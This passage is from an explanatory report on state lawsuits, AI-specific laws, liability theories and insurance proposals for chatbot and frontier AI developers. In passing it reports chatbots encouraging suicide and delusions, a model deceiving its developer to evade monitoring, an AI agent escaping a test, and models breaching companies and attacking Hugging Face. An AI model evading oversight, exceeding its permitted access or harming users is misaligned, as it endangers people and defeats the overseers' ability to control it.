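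OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures suggest that ChatGPT holds teenagers' attention much less than Instagram, where they average about an hour a day. The figures are a weaker answer to claims about suicide or drug advice, because a single conversation can do serious harm. Like Meta, OpenAI has asked the states for rules that cover the whole industry.

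### Character.AI and the sale of private chats

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including some that users have invented. Kentucky sued its maker, Character Technologies, in January 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The state accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that it presented a dangerous product as harmless entertainment and exploited children's data.

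Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. Two days later, a group of attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company or its data would have to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post, describes their notice as a reservation of rights, not yet an objection. The notice gave a figure of more than 21.6 million American accounts, citing Kentucky's complaint.

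On 24 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names them all. The coalition includes California and Florida, which took opposite sides on the Meta settlement.

The states objected to the sale on grounds of privacy and deception. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they said that Character.AI planned to sell chat histories together with account details, internet addresses and the risk scores it had given to users it flagged. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors, and more than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to registered minors. Yet the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data,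 AGs say*, adds that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was one day old when the company picked it.

A promise of that kind has legal force in bankruptcy. Under federal law, a bankrupt company that promised not to transfer customers' personal information can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the promise or a judge approves it. The judge can approve the sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has reviewed it and the judge has considered whether it would break other laws, including state consumer statutes. States used this rule in 2025, when more than two dozen of them went to court over the sale of customers' DNA data by the bankrupt genetic-testing company 23andMe. The judge nevertheless approved a sale to a non-profit that was led by 23andMe's co-founder and had promised to honour the company's privacy policy.

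The company planned to hold the auction on 1 December. A sale that excluded accounts registered to minors would still include about 19 million others, including those of any children who gave a false age when they signed up.

Bankruptcy may leave Kentucky's penalty claim worth very little. A state can usually continue a consumer case against a bankrupt company, but it has to wait with the other creditors for any money. At Kentucky's maximum of $2,000 per violation, 10,000 violations would cost $20 million, which may be more than a bankrupt company has left for the state. Meta can pay billions out of profit, but a small AI developer may have nothing of value except its software and its users' data.

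### Letters and investigations

Attorneys general had been warning AI companies for more than a year before most of these lawsuits. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to the main developers after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. They ended the letter by warning the companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

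In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for independent audits, public incident reports and clear warnings, and argued that some chatbot answers might already break state law. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without consent.

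A letter of this kind imposes no duty and carries no penalty. It can still matter in a later lawsuit, because a company that has received one can hardly claim it did not know about the risk. Such knowledge is relevant where penalties depend on a wilful violation, as they do in Kentucky.

Some states have gone further and opened investigations or sued. Texas began investigating Character.AI in December 2024 under its laws on children's safety and privacy. In August 2025 it opened a separate investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental-health tools. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, alleging that Snap was deceptive about the chatbot's safety and broke the state's privacy law. California and Arizona opened investigations of Grok in January 2026, and California ordered xAI to stop producing the images, citing its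 laws against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material as well as consumer law.

In September 2024 Texas settled an early case, without a penalty, against Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI software that summarises patients' records. Texas alleged that the company had advertised an error rate that was probably inaccurate. A case about a number in an advertisement is the simplest kind of AI case for a state to bring. Pieces denied the allegation but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about the product's risks.

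Meta's national settlement may still allow a case about its chatbots. The states reserved some investigations of Meta, but no public evidence shows that any of them concern chatbots. New Mexico's position is clearer because it already has a court order against sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

At the federal level, the FTC demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies in September 2025. A year later, it was reportedly about to escalate a wider inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At about the same time, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Donald Trump. A voluntary framework does not displace state law, and it may give states more grounds to act, because a company can mislead people by claiming to follow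 the framework when it doesn't.

### Laws written for AI

The lawsuits rely mainly on general statutes, but several states have also passed laws specifically for AI developers.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclose that a companion chatbot is not human; have a suicide protocol; protect minors | No civil penalty; users can claim $1,000 per violation |
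| New York companion law | November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that the chatbot is not human | $15,000 per day |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Texas TRAIGA | January 2026 | Do not build AI intended to encourage self-harm, crime or unlawful discrimination | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot correct |
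| Utah mental-health chatbot law | May 2025 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; do not sell users' health information | $2,500 per violation |

SB 53 is the law closest to the subject of California's lawsuit. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

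SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer must normally report one to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack that damages computers but injures nobody may therefore fall outside the reporting duty, and many of OpenAI's 80 incidents probably did. This may help explain why the title page of California's complaint cites older and broader laws. SB 53 could still be relevant in such a case, because the unfair competition law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

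SB 243 lets an injured user sue for a court order and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but it creates no penalty for the state to collect. To seek one, an attorney general would have to take the same route and sue under the unfair competition law, for up to $2,500 per violation.

The maximum penalties in the new laws can be much smaller than those in ordinary consumer law. One violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, the same as the maximum for 400 violations of the unfair competition law. Suppose a developer makes one misleading statement about catastrophic risk and a million Californians read it. The developer would owe up to $1 million under SB 53, but up to $2.5 billion under the unfair competition law if a judge counted each reader as a violation. For the smallest company that SB 53's strictest duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's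 revenue. New York's daily penalty is not much more severe. A company that ignored the state's AI companion law for a year would owe about $5.5 million.

A state could more easily win the smaller penalties under the AI laws. To prove that a developer published no framework or reported an incident late, the state does not need evidence of who read what, and the number of violations is usually obvious. Once a company has published its safety plan under these laws, investigators can also compare the plan with what the company did. Any gap may support a deception claim, which carries larger penalties.

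### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Congress could weaken much of this by overriding state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Forty attorneys general objected. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar one to a defence bill failed later that year.

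Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, without waiting for Congress. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. That is harder when Congress has passed no general law on AI.

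In March 2026 the White House recommended that a federal law bar states from regulating how companies develop AI and from penalising a developer because someone else used its model unlawfully. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one, as Barmann notes. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said in October that members had introduced more than 150 bills and that most had not received a committee vote. He called it "foolish" to wait for them, according to Opsahl. For now, SB 53 and the other state laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them.

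General consumer law would probably survive most versions of federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House's 2025 text exempted general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. A Senate compromise would have protected certain laws, including those against unfair and deceptive practices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A developer could have used that condition to fight an order to redesign its chatbot.

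The scope of the White House's version would also be open to dispute. A state could still sue OpenAI for misleading parents about ChatGPT. California's nuisance claim would be more vulnerable, because the state is asking a judge to change how a company tests its models, which OpenAI could describe as regulating AI development. The claims that ChatGPT coached people to hurt others might face the objection that the state was punishing OpenAI for somebody else's crime. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be most at risk because they regulate AI development directly.

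## Whether courts could hold AI developers to account in the same way

The state lawsuits against OpenAI borrow heavily from the case against Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight complaints filed in October share the same lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble those against Meta. Families began suing chatbot companies before the states did, so judges have already faced some of the questions the state cases will raise.

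### Why the approach could work

Consumer statutes cover trade in general, so an attorney general can use them against a chatbot company without waiting for a new law. The state has to identify a misleading statement, and AI developers often make claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix list some of the assurances that the eight states call a façade, including OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and its app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+.

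Some of these claims are easier to test than others. OpenAI could defend the word "trustworthy" as puffery, as Meta did with many of its statements. But a company's records should show how much computing power its safety researchers received.

A state does not have to prove injury in a deception claim. This helps the state even more in cases about chatbots than in cases about social media, because researchers have had less time to study the effects of chatbots.

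Chatbots also leave better evidence than social media feeds. The states could rarely show what a particular teenager had seen on Instagram, but a chat log records every word on both sides. Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, is among the parents suing OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that he told a reporter the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions.

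### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) considers the word "another" central to the dispute over AI. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A developer that is even partly responsible for creating a chatbot's answer should therefore lose protection for that answer.

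Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that he said AI can generate poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". But remarks at a hearing aren't binding, and Reason still calls the issue "hotly debated".

A developer can argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, in the training data and in the user's prompt. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people also build sentences from words they already know and are still responsible for the result. The developer's argument is more convincing when a chatbot reproduces an existing web page, so legal protection could vary from one answer to the next.

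Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to apply Section 230 as broadly as they could. He noted that some courts had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Gonzalez Rogers used similar reasoning to protect Meta's recommendations, but Meta's algorithms chose among posts that users had written. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have ruled out immunity for AI-generated content.

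The best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, does little to settle this question. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI had manipulated him with characters that posed as real people and as a lover. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, not Section 230, so she did not rule on Section 230 in her May 2025 decision. The company's lawyers may have thought Section 230 was a weak defence, or may have wanted to avoid an early loss on it.

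Federal judges in northern California have considered whether Section 230 protects social networks when they use AI tools. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which X kept its protection despite using AI to moderate posts, with *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), in which using AI to enhance or revise advertisements might not be protected. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), Blavin and Nguyen think the two Meta cases show that courts have become more reluctant to apply the law at an early stage if AI tools allegedly helped to make content unlawful.

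If a company risks losing its protection by letting AI rewrite someone else's advertisement, it should be at greater risk when its model writes the whole text. A state suing over ChatGPT's answers is therefore probably in a better position than the states that sued over infinite scroll. But none of these rulings settles the question, because none concerned a chatbot's own words.

Early rulings in families' lawsuits against OpenAI have mostly been procedural. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, while a related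 case over her death continued in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) lists claims of strict liability, negligence and breach of the unfair competition law in both cases.

If a federal judge in California rejects an AI developer's Section 230 defence, the developer will have to wait until after trial to appeal. The Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled this way in Meta's case, and the same reasoning should apply to AI companies.

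### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage". The free-speech organisation FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that she had ignored the developers, whose expressive choices in training and tuning a model shape its output. On the other side, TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, argued that a model generates text by statistical methods, without the human intent that makes words speech.

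AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that precedent favoured the company, because courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims over media that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. But unlike a film or song, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot composes its reply to one child and can respond to signs that the child is in danger. That seems a good reason not to apply the older cases automatically.

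The Free Speech Center reported that Conway did let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. A judge could therefore decide that a model has no right to speak and still refuse to issue an order that would stop adults from reading its output.

She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check is easy to classify as a defect. A character's declaration of love is harder to classify, because the app is meant to produce such sentences. The distinction between design and content caused trouble in the Meta case and will cause more trouble in AI cases.

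No appeal court reviewed her reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case has reportedly settled, along with similar ones in four states, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*.

The uncertainty matters most to attorneys general if they sue over what a chatbot says. A First Amendment defence helps a developer much less when a state sues over the company's own sales claims, because the amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

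### Slow cases and other people's acts

The Meta case took almost five years from the announcement of the investigation to the settlement. ChatGPT was released a year after the case began. A state that spends five years on a case about one AI model may win an order about software that nobody uses any more. It would do better to ask for rules on practices that outlast a model, such as age checks, testing and the reporting of threats.

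Often someone other than the developer directly harms the victim. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It had earlier said that the chatbot gave answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm (Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). The widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

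OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), families filed seven lawsuits claiming that the company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities. They still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to report the account and that a report would probably have prevented the attack. If they win solely because OpenAI had flagged the account, other developers may monitor their users less. The rules on children's data created a similar incentive, according to Meta's 2020 memo, by rewarding "not knowing". A duty to look for such threats would remove that incentive but reduce users' privacy.

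Several companies can also share responsibility. Garcia sued Google for its alleged part in developing Character.AI's technology, citing Google's 2021 decision not to release an earlier model after employees raised concerns. Conway found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider anything Google had done since to correct the problem. At trial, a developer and the business that built an app on its model could each blame the other.

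### The developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the expected cost of the lawsuits is only $0.5 billion.

A safety measure that removed the risk for $2 billion would leave society $8 billion better off but the developer $1.5 billion worse off, so a company that cares only about profit would not buy it. Raising the penalty does not help, because a court that awarded $10 trillion could still collect only $50 billion. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full award judgment-proof.

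Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could compensate the victims. The worst of these, human extinction, would also leave no courts to award damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making developers pay for part of the risk before a disaster happens.

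### Strict liability and damages for near-misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps in American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can punish defendants with damages beyond compensation (punitive damages) only in narrow circumstances.

Negligence is hard to prove if nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe. The victim has to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, and there may not be one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes strict liability instead, comparing frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts reserve this rule for activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even with reasonable care. Training the most powerful models may qualify, since few companies do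 it, but using a chatbot is now far too common to qualify.

Weil would have courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, because a developer could not pay for the larger harm itself. In the example above, lawsuits leave $9.5 billion of expected harm uncovered, which is 1% of the $950 billion that the developer could never pay. Suppose the same weakness also has a 50% chance of first causing a small accident with $100 million of damage. If a court would add $19 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the expected cost to the developer is $9.5 billion, which makes the $2 billion safety measure worth paying for.

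The plan depends heavily on numbers that a jury would have to estimate. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% rather than 1%, the right award is $1.9 billion. If the small accident has only a 10% chance, the award has to rise to $95 billion, which is more than the developer is worth, so the original problem returns.

It would also face constitutional objections. An award of $19 billion would be 190 times the $100 million of actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards at ten times the damage or more would be lawful. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout raises the due-process problem and doubts that such an indirect and unpredictable signal would make developers more careful.

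Readers of Weil's essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also worried that a developer might prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the discussion of the essay, Weil agreed that this could happen and proposed making the award depend on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but to apply it, courts would have to answer a technical question on which AI researchers may disagree.

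### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised. If the developer in the example had to insure itself for $200 billion, the 1% risk would cost at least $2 billion in premiums. Taking the safety measure would save it that sum and $0.5 billion of its own expected losses, more than the measure costs. For the premiums to fall, the insurer would have to be able to tell that the risk had fallen.

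In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout uses nuclear power as a model and proposes that frontier developers bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for a defined class of critical AI accidents. Exclusive liability means victims can claim only from the developer, which reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy. The limit makes the risk insurable, and Trout would set it well above what the developer could pay alone.

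Victims or taxpayers would bear any loss beyond the limit. Exclusive liability would also protect a careless business that had misused the model. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

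The government could insure the risks that private insurers will not cover and charge each developer according to its risk. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages if officials can set the charges accurately, because there would be fewer lawsuits and developers would know more clearly what to fix. But officials have no better data on past accidents than insurers do, and Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

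### Duties before release

A legislature could instead require developers to test a model, or obtain permission, before releasing it. This duty would apply before anyone is hurt, regardless of the developer's wealth. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until such regulation exists.

Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Regulators also have to specify in advance which precautions are enough, and they usually know less about a new model than the company does. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to requiring developers to let outsiders test a model, since testing can produce the knowledge that regulators lack.

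Lawmakers can write a specific prohibition much more easily than they could describe every way in which an autonomous system might go wrong. Minnesota, for example, has banned AI tools that create nude images of real people, a harm that lawmakers could describe precisely. xAI sued to stop the law, but in September 2026 a court again refused to block it, finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

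### How three cases might go

| Case | Most suitable claim | Strongest defence | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a child | Product liability for the family; deception or unfairness for a state | The chatbot did not cause the harm | Damages; safeguards for minors |
| A developer misdescribes its safety testing | Deception | The statement was vague or unimportant to consumers | Civil penalties; accurate disclosure |
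| An autonomous system causes large-scale damage | Negligence for victims; public nuisance for a state | The developer took reasonable care | Changes to testing; damages up to what the developer can pay |

#### A chatbot that harms a child

The family has to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the child's injury. Conway accepted early in *Garcia* that the chatbot was a product, but another judge may not. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, would apply product liability law to AI systems.

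To prove a defect, a family can point to a safer design the company could have used. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI had technology to stop dangerous conversations. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports their claim that the company used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that the safeguard was impractical.

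Causation is harder to prove, because a chat log records what the chatbot told a teenager but not what the teenager would have done without it, and many of these children were already in distress. The speech defence could end a case sooner, but *Garcia* shows that a judge may let the claims go forward. A state can avoid both problems by suing over what the company told parents about safety.

A court can award the family damages and order changes, and it can act quickly if the request is narrow. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, about a week after his alleged victim sued (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). An order to check ages or suspend accounts is easier to defend than one that forbids a subject, because users can claim a right to read about it.

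#### A false claim about safety testing

The Meta approach fits best when an AI developer has misrepresented its testing to the public. A state has to prove what the developer told the public, what testing it actually did, and that the difference would matter to a reasonable consumer. Section 230 is almost irrelevant, because the statements are the company's own.

NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most of about a dozen private lawsuits allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release it before Google's Gemini. The lawyer in one of them, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta. A week of testing may be careless, but it is not deceptive by itself. To show deception, a state would need a statement that the short schedule made misleading, such as a claim that experts had spent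 months on tests that took days.

The developer would probably argue that its words were too vague to be false, or that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot by reading a safety report. The first defence is stronger, because schools and parents do care whether someone has tested a product, even if they never read the technical details. A company might also argue that an essay about the risks of AI contributes to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. A state should therefore prefer to base its case on statements from sales pages and app stores.

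If the state wins, the judge can impose civil penalties and order the company to correct the claim, publish its methods or accept an outside auditor. The total penalty will again depend on whether the judge counts violations by the number of statements or the number of readers.

#### An autonomous system that causes large-scale damage

An AI agent that escaped during a test might shut down the payment systems of thousands of businesses. Nobody would have bought the agent, so consumer law would fit badly unless the developer had misled the public about its controls. Iowa's complaint against OpenAI already includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

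The federal hacking statute may be hard to use against AI developers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the statute forbids, and Techdirt notes that the challenge is to work out which person. A victim would also have to prove intent, and a developer whose agent broke into a system against instructions can argue that no human meant it to.

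Under negligence law, the businesses would have to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and show that it would have prevented the shutdown. Many would face another obstacle because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that had lost customers during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A state suing for public nuisance could avoid the rule because it would be asking the court to end a public danger, not to replace lost sales.

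After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three companies during security tests, so the developer could no longer say that nobody foresaw such an escape. It would have a better chance arguing that it followed industry best practice. Strict liability would remove that defence, but a court would first have to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous.

If a developer worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, most victims would collect very little even if they won in court. A nuisance order is most useful after a smaller incident, when a judge can still require isolated test systems, better monitoring or a halt to a dangerous experiment. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and asked a judge to order changes to how the company tests its models.
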